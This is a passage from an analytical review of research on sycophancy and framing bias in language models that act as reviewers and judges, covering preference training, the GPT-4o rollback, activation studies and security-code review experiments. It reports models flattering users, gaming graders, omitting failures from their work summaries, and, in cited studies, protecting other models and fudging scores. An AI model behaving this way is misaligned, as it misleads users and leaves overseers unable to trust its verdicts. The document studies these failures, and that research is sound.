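Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the preference model, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of feature $i$. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though authoritativeness was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, so the data favor both truth and agreement, which causes problems when the two conflict.

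This evidence is correlational because nobody rewrote an answer to agree more with the user while keeping everything else the same. The feature labels also came from GPT-4, which was itself trained on human feedback.

### When raters can't spot the error

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether Claude 2's preference model scores truthful replies above replies that agree with a user's mistake. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, based on how likely Claude 2 rated each to be true. In each test, a user stated the misconception and the preference model scored three replies: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user.

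The agreeable reply outscored the bare correction 95% of the time. Much of that gap probably reflects a preference for detail, since the bare correction explained nothing. The explained correction is a fairer comparison. It usually outscored the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply still scored higher 45% of the time. These figures are close to worst-case, because the researchers had used a related preference model to pick each agreeable reply from 4,096 attempts.

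Crowd-workers also compared the agreeable replies with the explained corrections, without the internet or any other way to check facts. They tended to choose the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeable replies were not flattering them. They had trouble telling a good argument for something false from a good one for something true. Preference training can therefore reward agreement with a mistaken user even when every rater wants the truth.

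The effect of training on such a preference model is less clear. When researchers used Claude 2's preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated users' wrong answers and false attributions less often. But they were more sycophantic than the answers the same preference model picked when it was first asked for truthfulness. Feedback, the task closest to reviewing a test report, became more sycophantic during reinforcement learning in both Claude 2 and a second model. Claude 2 also repeated users' mistakes more often, and the second model's factual answers became more sycophantic.

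Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so preference training can't be the only cause. Yao and colleagues also found that base models already defer to claims in the prompt, which supports this. A plausible reason is that replies in human writing usually accept what the previous message assumed, and a model that predicts text well will reproduce that pattern.

### The GPT-4o update

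In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and had to withdraw the update within days. The update combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

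Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test (a trial that compares two versions on real users) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but the company had no release test for it, and its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

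The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting flattery. It partly measures how often users give a thumbs-up, which the update had trained the model to earn, so a more flattering model would be expected to score better. The testers' impressions were more useful because they did not depend on the signal that OpenAI had optimised. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over such concerns even when its metrics look good.

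OpenAI says only that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Neither post describes a version trained without the thumbs signal, so the case fits the preference explanation but doesn't rule out other causes.

### Rewarding the appearance of success

Reinforcement learning can also go wrong without human raters. In many training tasks, a model writes code or operates software, and an automatic grader determines whether it succeeded. Passing is nearly the same as doing the task when the grader can check everything that matters, but otherwise the model can earn the reward by only appearing to succeed.

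Suppose a model has failed at a task. If it admits this, it earns no reward. If it claims success, the grader misses the problem 30% of the time and gives full marks. The false claim earns 30% of full marks on average, so training favours it unless the grader rewards admissions of failure or penalises the false claims it catches. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has described AIs overselling their work much as this would predict.

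Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 provides some direct evidence from training. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from throughout the model's reinforcement learning and used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, to summarise them and flag concerning behaviour. In about one training episode in a thousand, Opus 4.8 considered how to pass a grader without doing the task as intended. It sometimes chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch, or presented an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

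In one example, a user asked an early version of the model to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. The task didn't mention a grader, but the model speculated that a grader's clock might show an earlier date and considered how to satisfy the grader, instead of asking the user what to do. Anthropic found no clear cases of similar overt reasoning in the final model. It still called the growth of such speculation the most concerning trend in the model's training, because the trend may mean that the model prioritizes appearing to succeed over succeeding.

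According to Anthropic, the trend did not lead to more unwanted outward behaviour, and several measures improved. When asked to summarise coding work that had partly failed, Opus 4.8 left out important problems 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview. But when Mythos Preview reviewed the draft assessment, it pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming, meaning behaviour aimed at scoring well in training. Anthropic agreed that better measurements were desirable.

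Reasoning about graders may also be more common than the model's written reasoning shows. Anthropic used another model to translate samples of Opus 4.8's internal activity into short descriptions. In around 5% of sampled training episodes, the descriptions referred to a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's text had mentioned. Most of these cases may be harmless, and a classifier flagged only 0.5% of all episodes as exploiting the grader. Anthropic calls the method preliminary and does not trust it for precise rates.

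None of these graders was a person hoping for a particular verdict, so the link to requesters is an inference. If training teaches a model to predict what its assessor will accept, the model may treat "we expect this to be fine" as information about what will count as a good review.

### Does the model still represent the accurate answer?

A model that gives an agreeable but wrong answer might have lost track of the right one, or might represent it internally and answer differently anyway. Researchers study this through activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. A common method averages the activations $h$ over examples that show a behaviour and subtracts the average over examples that don't:

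$$w=\bar h_{\text{behaviour}}-\bar h_{\text{no behaviour}}$$

The resulting direction, $w$, may correspond to the behaviour. To test whether it has a causal role, researchers "steer" the model by adding a multiple of $w$ to its activations as it runs, then check whether the behaviour becomes more common.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tracks how strongly a model favours the correct answer at each layer. The researchers also copied activations from a run without the user's opinion into a run that included it to suppress sycophancy, and did the reverse to induce sycophancy. According to the summary in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), they argue that the model represents the correct answer internally and then overrides it. Consistent with this, Pandey found that models carry a signal that a statement is wrong even as they agree with it.

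Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and exaggerated praise of the user. They used simple arithmetic and factual questions that the model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions in the model's activations for true and false agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.07, so the model represented the two kinds of agreement differently even though both repeat the user's claim. Praise had its own direction throughout, and steering any one of the three behaviours had little effect on the other two. A developer could therefore stop a model from endorsing false claims without stopping it from praising weak work.

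Without steering, the model almost never agreed with a false claim on these easy questions. The direction for false agreement may therefore partly reflect that a sentence is false, and have less to do with pleasing the requester.

In realistic transcripts, Anthropic similarly found that an internal feature it labels "not legitimate" became active when Opus 4.8 abandoned a correct factual or technical claim after a user objected. Anthropic describes these cases as knowing, though not necessarily strategic, dishonesty. They came from transcripts already flagged as concerning, and Anthropic gives no rate, so they show that this can happen in a recent model but not how often.

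Models differ in how clearly their text reveals sycophancy. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) compares how well classifiers detect it from a model's activations and from the text alone. In a Falcon model, the sycophancy may be mostly a matter of wording. In an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model based on Llama, however, the classifiers did about 15 percentage points better with activations, so a reviewer's written reasoning may give no sign that the requester's hopes affected its verdict.

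Models also differ in how similarly they represent sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained classifiers to recognise one kind from a model's activations and tested them on the other. A classifier trained on factual cases scored 0.91 on opinion cases in Gemma-3-12B but only 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In a model like Llama, evidence about factual errors may be of little use for predicting sycophancy on questions of judgment, such as whether a weakness in a test report is serious.

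Steering experiments give mixed results. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), strong steering cut sycophantic agreement to 9%, while agreement with correct factual claims stayed at 72%. The steering direction overlapped almost equally with both kinds of agreement, so a difference in overlap does not explain this result. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* cites a study of persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. Vectors for doubt and scrutiny achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction in sycophancy achieved by a direction built specifically for that purpose, although the two kinds of direction were largely independent. This suggests that the character a model adopts affects how readily it agrees. However, the citing paper's own search for a usable direction in two small models failed.

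### What the causes predict for experts and technical verdicts

Each cause would probably affect a model's response in a different way when an expert asks for a technical verdict. This is an inference from how training works, since none of the experiments above varied the requester's expertise.

If preference training is the main cause, requesters' expectations should sway models' technical judgments more than their answers about everyday facts, because raters reward persuasive errors most often when they can't check them. Developers could reduce this effect by hiring expert raters. But models may still defer more when the requester is an expert. Experts are usually right, so even careful raters will tend to reward agreement with them, and a model could learn to defer to anyone who sounds like an expert. Training on users' own ratings should have a broader effect, making feedback warmer whenever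 people seem invested in the work, including when they are experts reviewing their own models.

If training against imperfect graders matters more, the model would adjust its judgments to what the requester seems able to check. It would review work more carefully for an expert who looks likely to rerun the tests than for a manager in a hurry. It would be lenient mainly in judgments that no test can settle, such as how much a known weakness matters. It would also report more faults, including some that aren't real, to a requester who seems to want them.

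Deference that models learn from ordinary text should depend less on who is asking. An optimistic launch memo attached to a report could then shift the model's verdict on it about as much as the same optimism from the requester would.

Preference training and grader training should therefore have opposite effects on how models treat experts, with more deference in one case and more care in the other. An experiment could help separate them by changing only the requester's apparent expertise while keeping the report and the stated hope the same.

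Research on internal representations can help show whether a cue changes a judge's threshold or its discrimination. If the model passes a report but still internally represents a fault in it as a fault, the cue has probably raised its threshold, and asking again neutrally should get the model to report the fault. This is most likely for plain errors, such as a miscalculated failure rate. When asked whether a failure rate is acceptable, the model may have no settled answer for the cue to override, and the requester's hopes may help form its judgment.

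## Does being told that something is safe or good reduce the faults a model reports?

Code with documented security bugs allows a stricter test than essays or cat names, because researchers can check whether a model's verdict is correct. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code many times and changed only the sentences around it.

Their main dataset has 435 vulnerable snippets of C and C++ and a benign counterpart for each. A second one adds 970 Python and 1,242 Java snippets, all vulnerable, so it can reveal missed bugs but not false alarms. Each model acted as a security reviewer and returned a verdict, a line number and an explanation of at most ten words. The neutral request asked it to review the code and identify whether it was safe or vulnerable. The other requests added or substituted one of these cues:

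| Kind of cue | Reassuring version | Alarming version |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A principal security engineer, formerly of Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero | A newly hired junior developer |
| Author | A long-time contributor with thousands of accepted patches | A first-time contributor with none |
| Consequence | Correctly identifying safe code keeps development running smoothly | Missing vulnerable code can cause a security breach |
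| Task | Verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines | Identify potential violations of the guidelines |
| Earlier result | An automated analysis marked the code SAFE | An automated analysis marked it VULNERABLE |
| Earlier result | The code passed its pre-merge checks | The code did not pass |

The next table covers seven of the models on the C and C++ code. Each cell shows the percentage of vulnerable snippets the model flagged, then the percentage of benign snippets it flagged.

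| Model | Neutral | Marked SAFE | "Keeps development running" | Marked VULNERABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91 / 91 | 82 / 81 | 54 / 57 | 91 / 90 |
| Llama 3.3 | 52 / 49 | 28 / 23 | 11 / 7 | 69 / 68 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33 / 28 | 20 / 18 | 21 / 17 | 46 / 39 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 39 / 38 | 21 / 20 | 17 / 12 | 49 / 44 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 82 / 83 | 85 / 88 | 51 / 43 | 76 / 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90 / 86 | 90 / 89 | 69 / 67 | 81 / 78 |
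| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 / 63 | 61 / 51 | 53 / 49 | 89 / 84 |

The sentence about keeping development running had the largest effect. It reduced detection in all eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by an average of 25 points. The alarming sentence about the cost of a breach left average detection almost the same as with the neutral request. The sentence about development is a mild form of stakes framing. Its effect is the study's clearest evidence of a fault in the models' judgment, because the sentence contains no information about the code and so Bayes' rule can't justify changing a verdict in response to it.

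An earlier SAFE verdict is different because a real scanner's result is evidence, so some extra leniency may be reasonable. The verdict lowered detection in six models by 3 to 24 points and raised it slightly in Mistral and GPT-5.2. The vaguer statement that the code had passed its checks usually had less effect. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection fell 12 points after the explicit verdict but only about 2 after the vaguer statement.

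The principal engineer's name lowered detection by roughly 7 to 17 points in both Llama models, Mistral and DeepSeek, but raised it by 4 points in GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had nearly the same detection rate for the engineer's code as for the junior developer's, even though its result changed with the name on 27 vulnerable snippets. It found the bug in 12 of them only under the junior's name and in 15 only under the engineer's.

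Of the 144 differences in detection between a reassuring cue and its alarming counterpart, 133 were statistically significant. The results barely changed when Shahriar and colleagues reran a subset with the models' sampling randomness set to zero. In a separate 2026 experiment, saying that code was secure sharply reduced detection in some older models. Detection also fell by about 7 points in Claude Opus 4.5, but that drop was not statistically significant.

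### Do warnings help?

Warning models about bugs instead of reassuring them helps them catch more, but it also produces more false alarms. Asking for violations of the guidelines raised detection by 16 points on average, and false alarms rose by about as much. Across all 48 combinations of model and cue wording, each point of detection gained by switching from the reassuring to the alarming version came with 0.99 extra points of false alarms.

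Only 14 of the 48 combinations had a version that raised detection above the neutral level by more than it raised false alarms. All 14 involved open-weight models, and the largest net gain was under 4 points. No cue gave a net gain in GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In some of the extra detections, the model gave the right verdict but did not identify the actual bug. The principal engineer's name made GPT-5.2 more inclined to flag code, and it changed its verdict to "vulnerable" on nine vulnerable snippets that it had passed under both the neutral request and the junior developer's name. It named the actual bug in two of the nine, was partly right in two and was wrong in five. In one case, the code could crash on input with duplicate names, but GPT-5.2 reported a dangling pointer that did not exist. Scoring by verdict alone counts this as a correct detection.

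Shahriar and colleagues compare the cues to a volume knob, because they move a model's threshold but not its discrimination. The shift in threshold is well supported. The claim about discrimination is weaker, because these models discriminated very little even under the neutral request, where $d'$ works out at about 0.03 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.21 for GPT-5.2 and 0.27 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0 is guessing). A model that can hardly tell the two kinds of code apart will flag both at similar rates whatever the prompt says, so a cue that changes one rate must also change the other.

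*Represented but misread* (2026) tests the same idea better, though on a different kind of judgment. It applied manipulations meant to shift models' readiness to give one answer. The threshold shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons where no condition was close to its floor or ceiling, while discrimination shifted reliably in only three of them. Across all 72 comparisons, discrimination changed by 0.14 on average, with no consistent direction. So the volume-knob description is probably roughly right.

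A moving threshold isn't proof of bias either. Shahriar and colleagues argue that if an alarming cue merely led a model to inspect code more closely, false alarms on benign code would not rise. That rules out closer inspection as the whole explanation, but there is another legitimate one. If a model learns that vulnerable code is more common than it had assumed, it should flag more of everything. *Represented but misread* works out how much. When the stated share of positive cases goes from 20% to 80%, an ideal observer's log-odds rise by the same amount for every text:

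$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}-\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8}=\ln 16\approx 2.77$$

The base models it tested moved by only 6% to 51% of that, so models can also underuse information that they ought to use.

### When the neutral verdict is poor

These drops in detection may not always be harmful. Under the neutral request, Mistral flagged 83% of the benign snippets, which makes it nearly useless as a reviewer. A cue that makes such a model more lenient might improve its reviews.

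Mistral reported fewer faults when the prompt included the sentence about keeping development running. It missed 31 more of every 100 vulnerable snippets but wrongly flagged 40 fewer of every 100 benign ones, so its accuracy on the balanced dataset rose from 49% to 54%. The study's measure of usefulness doesn't include gains like this because it counts only cues that raise detection above the neutral level.

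Accuracy on a balanced dataset is a poor guide to whether the trade is worthwhile, though. Let $p$ be the share of items that are faulty, $\Delta H$ the loss of detections and $\Delta FA$ the reduction in false alarms. The reassuring cue pays off only if

$$\frac{\text{cost of a miss}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}}<\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\Delta FA}{\Delta H}$$

If half the snippets are vulnerable, the cue is harmful for Mistral when a miss is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one snippet in ten is vulnerable, that threshold rises to about 12. The corresponding thresholds for GPT-5.2 are 0.9 and 8. A team that scans thousands of mostly sound functions might accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. Someone reviewing a new model for serious faults probably wouldn't, since one missed fault could do far more harm than an afternoon spent on a false alarm.

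The objection is also weaker for models that weren't over-flagging. DeepSeek found only a third of the vulnerable snippets without the reassuring sentence and a fifth with it. Llama 3.3's detection rate fell from 52% to 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the best at telling vulnerable snippets from safe ones, and the gap between their detection and false alarm rates shrank from about 10 points to 5 and from about 12 to 7, respectively. With 435 snippets of each kind, changes of that size could be chance, but they give no sign that reassurance helps models that can already partly tell the two kinds apart.

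So a reassuring cue can improve a badly set threshold, but only by accident. A requester who wants fewer false alarms can say how much evidence the model needs before reporting a fault. This also lets other people see the choice and dispute it.

The choice of neutral request affects the conclusion here too, as it did in Parikh's experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 73% of the bugs when the prompt named no author, 83% when it named the principal engineer, and 82% when it named the junior developer. The one-point difference between the two authors suggests that seniority had almost no effect, but the gain of about 10 points over the neutral request suggests that mentioning any author helped.

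### Majorities and authorities

Researchers had found related effects in model judges before anyone tried them on code. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested six judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on choosing the better of two answers. To test the bandwagon effect, they used a prompt claiming that most people, such as 90%, preferred a particular answer. To test the authority effect, they added an invented citation to an answer.

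The judges changed 21% to 39% of their verdicts after the majority claim and 14% to 34% after the fake citation. They also changed 8% to 14% when they judged the same pair again with nothing added. GPT-4-Turbo changed 15.4% of its verdicts after a fake citation and 14.4% without one, so the citation may have had no effect on it. Claude 3.5 went from 8.5% to 39% after the majority claim, an increase that is much harder to attribute to ordinary variation between runs. The size of the claimed majority made little difference. The measure counts any changed verdict, so it can't show how many of the changes were toward the majority's choice.

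In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests on newer judges and measured accuracy, which shows whether their judgments got better or worse. They told the judges that a majority favoured the wrong answer. On four datasets in which people had labelled the better of two answers, average accuracy fell by 17 to 38 points. On multiple-choice questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, it fell by at most 4 points.

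Claims of authority showed almost the reverse pattern. When attached to a wrong answer, they lowered average accuracy on the factual questions by 11 to 17 points. On the preference datasets, they changed it by no more than 3 points, except for one dataset where accuracy rose by 8. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, dropped only from 94% to 91% in mathematics but from 69% to 52% in history, plausibly because it could work out the mathematics but had to recall the history. If so, confident experts would sway a reviewer most on technical claims that it can't verify.

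It is less clear whether reasoning protects a judge. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that a thinking mode made models more robust to every bias it tested, including the bandwagon effect. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are no more robust to majority opinion. Yet in their results, DeepSeek-R1 lost less accuracy than its non-reasoning relative DeepSeek-V3 on all four preference datasets, though GPT-4o, which also doesn't reason at length, lost less than both. Reasoning seems to help somewhat, and the choice of model may matter more.

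A judge model's explanation may not mention what swayed its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached labels to pairs of answers and then swapped them. GPT-4o and Gemini favoured answers labelled as human-written over those labelled as machine-written, and GPT-4o favoured those labelled as an expert's most of all. On a creative-writing benchmark, swapping the human and machine labels shifted verdicts by 16% for GPT-4o and 22% for Gemini. None of the explanations mentioned the labels. DeepSeek-R1's longer reasoning was more informative in the bandwagon test. Wang and colleagues describe the model evaluating the answers independently at first, then noticing the supposed consensus and revising its criteria to fit.

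### An author's standing in paper review

Reviewing a scientific paper is more like reviewing a test report than any of these tasks are. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The models reviewed each paper under the names of eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities, with its contents unchanged.

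The rating also usually stayed the same, with ties in 65% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the model. When the ratings differed, every model gave the higher one to the higher-ranked university more often. For accepted papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the higher rating to the stronger affiliation in 25% of comparisons and to the weaker one in 7%, compared with 1.7% and 1.1% for Llama 3.1 70B. A long publication record and a senior post also raised ratings. Some reviews cited the affiliation as a reason, including one that read, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign."

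Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated an average rating from the probability that a model assigned to each possible score. On this measure, ties nearly disappeared. Ministral 8B, which had given the same visible rating in 94% of comparisons for accepted papers, favoured the stronger university in 69% and the weaker in 27%. They interpret this as bias that later training hides. The direction is convincing, but these percentages, like the feedback positivity scores, ignore the size of each difference. Even a difference of 0.01 on a ten-point scale counts as favouring one university, so a small but consistent bias would produce the same result.

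Another audit suggests that the bias is small. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini about ten published articles, attributing each to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities. The less prestigious affiliations lowered quality scores by 1.0% when the model acted as editor and by 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. Recommendations to reject rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, which was barely statistically significant. All ten articles had passed review at a leading journal, so few were near rejection, and Howell and colleagues expect a larger effect on borderline work.

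Naming an author affected rejections more than the author's prestige did. It lowered reviewers' recommendations to reject by 1.7 points compared with an anonymous manuscript. Omitting the author itself affects judgments, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the code.

These shifts are far smaller than those in the code study. That might be because the cues only hint at quality, whereas a SAFE label states the verdict. It might also be because a full paper gives the model much more information than a short function does.

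### Noticing a fault and rating it

A model may report fewer faults because it notices fewer or because it dismisses more of those it notices as unimportant. If $n$ is the probability that it notices a fault and $r$ the probability that it reports one it has noticed, the detection rate is $n\times r$. Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate fell from 73% to 61% after it read that code was SAFE, and a drop in either factor could explain this. The distinction matters because asking again is more likely to recover a fault the model dismissed than one it didn't notice.

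Most of the studies above can't show whether a model missed a fault or considered it and dismissed it. A choice between two answers, or a single score for a paper, records only the final judgment. Shahriar and colleagues also collected short explanations, which they used to find bugs that models had flagged for the wrong reason. But when a model judges vulnerable code safe, a ten-word explanation doesn't show whether it considered the bug.

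False alarms fell along with detections, which fits two explanations. The cue may only have made the model play down what it found, or it may have made the model inspect the code less carefully and therefore mistake less correct code for bugs.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, a false assurance did not stop models from noticing the errors that Chen and colleagues had planted. The models acted as auditors, approving or rejecting restaurant recommendations against criteria such as price, and a customer review on the page always exposed the error. The most elaborate account of prior checking included a false claim that the violated criterion had been re-examined, yet the auditors still rejected every faulty recommendation at that level. More elaborate accounts also made some auditors reject more correct work, but across the whole experiment 98% of the correct rejections named the right criterion.

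That is a counterexample to the idea that reassurance always produces leniency, but it covers only faults in plain view. The code study suggests that less obvious faults can be more sensitive to framing. Some bugs require the reader to follow values through a function, while others have a recognisable surface pattern, such as memory that a program frees twice. Changing the supposed author shifted detection by 17 points for the first type and 9 for the second. Switching the earlier result between good and bad shifted it by 17 and 10 points. But the sentence about keeping development running lowered detection by similar amounts for both, 30 and 27 points below the neutral request, so framing can also make models miss obvious faults.

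Howell and colleagues' study of paper review offers a rough comparison because it asked for comments and scores in separate requests. Papers from the less prestigious universities received slightly lower scores and marginally more comments, though the difference in comments was not significant at the 5% level. The number of comments doesn't show whether the model found additional weaknesses or just mentioned more trivial ones.

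A cleaner test would use documents with known faults and have the model list everything it noticed before rating how serious each item was. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) provides some of the material for this test. It plants errors in manuscripts, such as an abstract that claims a 2.5-fold speed-up where the results report 2.25, and estimates the odds that a model detects each one. Having models review those manuscripts under reassuring and neutral requests would show whether reassurance removes errors from the list or only lowers their severity ratings. Lowered ratings would be easy to miss in a published assessment, because it would still include every fault but describe each as minor.

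## Do deadlines, consequences or expressed confidence make a verdict more lenient?

The consequence cue in the code study was about keeping development on track. Gupta and colleagues instead told judges how their scores would affect the model that had written the responses, which is closer to what an AI reviewer faces when assessing a new model before launch. Three judges labelled the same 1,520 responses safe or unsafe under each of four system prompts, for 18,240 judgments in all.

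The questions came from HarmBench and WildGuard, which contain harmful requests, and from MT-Bench, a set of general questions. Each benchmark had four kinds of response. "Correct" responses were helpful and within policy, "incorrect" responses were subtly harmful or misleading, "refusals" declined to help, and "jailbroken" responses were openly harmful texts from existing datasets. For a question about household chemicals, the correct response warned that bleach and ammonia produce a toxic gas and advised ventilation, while the incorrect response presented the same reaction as general knowledge and left out the precautions.

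The neutral system prompt described the judge only as a helpful AI assistant. The others each added one of the three stakes cues: retraining for low scores, permanent shutdown for low scores, or release to millions of users for high scores. The table shows the percentage of incorrect responses that each judge labeled unsafe.

| Benchmark and judge | Neutral | Retraining | Shutdown | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
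| HarmBench, Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| HarmBench, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| HarmBench, DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| WildGuard, Qwen2.5-72B | 41.3 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| WildGuard, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 34.9 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 37.2 |
| WildGuard, DeepSeek-V3 | 43.3 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 39.3 |

On HarmBench, every judge flagged fewer incorrect responses under every cue. The largest drop was in DeepSeek-R1-32B, whose rate fell from 33.1% to 23.3% under the release cue. (The paper's discussion attributes that drop to the shutdown cue, but its tables show otherwise.) On WildGuard, only DeepSeek-V3 was consistently more lenient.

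### Would a judge that weighed the consequences be lenient?

Consequences say nothing about whether a response is harmful, but they can be a legitimate reason to change how much evidence a judge requires. Let $q$ be the probability, in the judge's estimate, that a response is harmful. If missing a harmful response costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ and wrongly flagging a safe one costs $C_{\text{FA}}$, the judge should flag the response when

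$$q>\frac{C_{\text{FA}}}{C_{\text{FA}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

With equal costs, the judge should flag anything above 50%. If a miss is four times as costly, it should flag anything above 20%.

Retraining or shutting down a sound model is wasteful, so cues that mention these consequences make false alarms worse and could justify some leniency. The release cue should make judges stricter, because a missed fault would reach millions of people. Gupta and colleagues predicted this, but on HarmBench the judges became more lenient under the cue. The flag rate fell in 9 of 12 comparisons (three judges and four kinds of response). Because shutdown is permanent, it should also have produced more leniency than retraining, but the average fall was 2.0 points for shutdown and 3.2 for retraining. We would expect neither result if the judges were deliberately weighing the consequences.

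Gupta and colleagues suggest that training has taught the models to avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. But a "safe" verdict also benefits the model under review in all three conditions, so a judge that favoured that model would be lenient in each. There is some evidence of such favouritism elsewhere. All eight models tested in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* took unauthorised steps to protect another model, and Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes models fudging scores. If favouritism were the cause, the threat of shutdown should have had the largest effect, but on HarmBench it didn't. However, the shutdown prompt also called the evaluation a "critical safety audit", which may have made the judges stricter.

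The release result is also less consistent than the paper's term "deployment paradox" suggests. On WildGuard, the release cue raised the flag rate in six comparisons and lowered it in three. DeepSeek-R1-32B, which had the largest drop on HarmBench, flagged all four kinds of response more often with the cue on WildGuard.

### Threshold and discrimination in one judge

DeepSeek-R1-32B's HarmBench results also show whether the cues changed its threshold or its discrimination. Treating incorrect responses as faulty and correct ones as sound gives these values:

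| System prompt | Incorrect flagged | Correct flagged | Discrimination $d'$ | Threshold $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 33.1% | 9.4% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Retraining | 26.0% | 6.0% | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| Shutdown | 30.8% | 5.5% | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Release | 23.3% | 8.1% | 0.67 | 1.06 |

Under the retraining cue, both flag rates fell and $d'$ hardly changed, so only the threshold moved. Qwen2.5-72B showed the same pattern in the earlier example. Under the release cue, the judge flagged about 15 fewer incorrect responses but only 2 fewer correct ones. Its threshold rose by about as much as under the other cues, but its discrimination also fell. This is worse than a higher threshold alone, because the judge misses more faults with almost no reduction in false alarms.

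With about 150 responses of each kind, though, the standard error of each $d'$ is about 0.18, so the fall from 0.88 to 0.67 could easily be chance. The shutdown cue appeared to improve discrimination by about the same amount, for no obvious reason. The rise in the threshold is more believable because it appears under all three cues, although all three comparisons use the same neutral run.

### How much of the effect survives a closer look?

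Gupta and colleagues report that the flag rate fell or stayed the same in 58 of the 72 comparisons on HarmBench and WildGuard, and that this would almost never happen by chance. In their detailed tables, the count is 56, with 46 falls and 10 unchanged rates, and the rate rose in the other 16. Counting unchanged rates as lenient is generous, because six of the ten could not have fallen. They are for refusals that Qwen2.5-72B never flagged under the neutral prompt.

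The test also treats the 72 comparisons as independent, but they use only 24 neutral rates, each compared with three cues. If a judge flagged unusually many responses in its neutral run by chance, all three cues would appear to make it more lenient. This is a particular concern for DeepSeek-R1-32B, which ran with some sampling randomness. Averaging across the three cues gives 24 shifts, of which 17 are falls, 5 are rises and 2 are zero. If falls and rises were equally likely, at least 17 of the 22 nonzero shifts would be falls a little under 1% of the time. This is still reasonable evidence of leniency, though the shifts aren't fully independent because the judges assessed the same responses.

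Almost all of this evidence comes from HarmBench, which has 11 falls and no rises, while WildGuard has 6 falls and 5 rises. The average shift across all kinds of response is −2.7 points on HarmBench and −0.5 on WildGuard. The paper gives averages of −2.2 to −3.5 points for the two benchmarks combined, larger than its own tables support. It also reports that five of the largest individual shifts are statistically significant, but the largest shifts in a big table are the most likely to look significant by chance.

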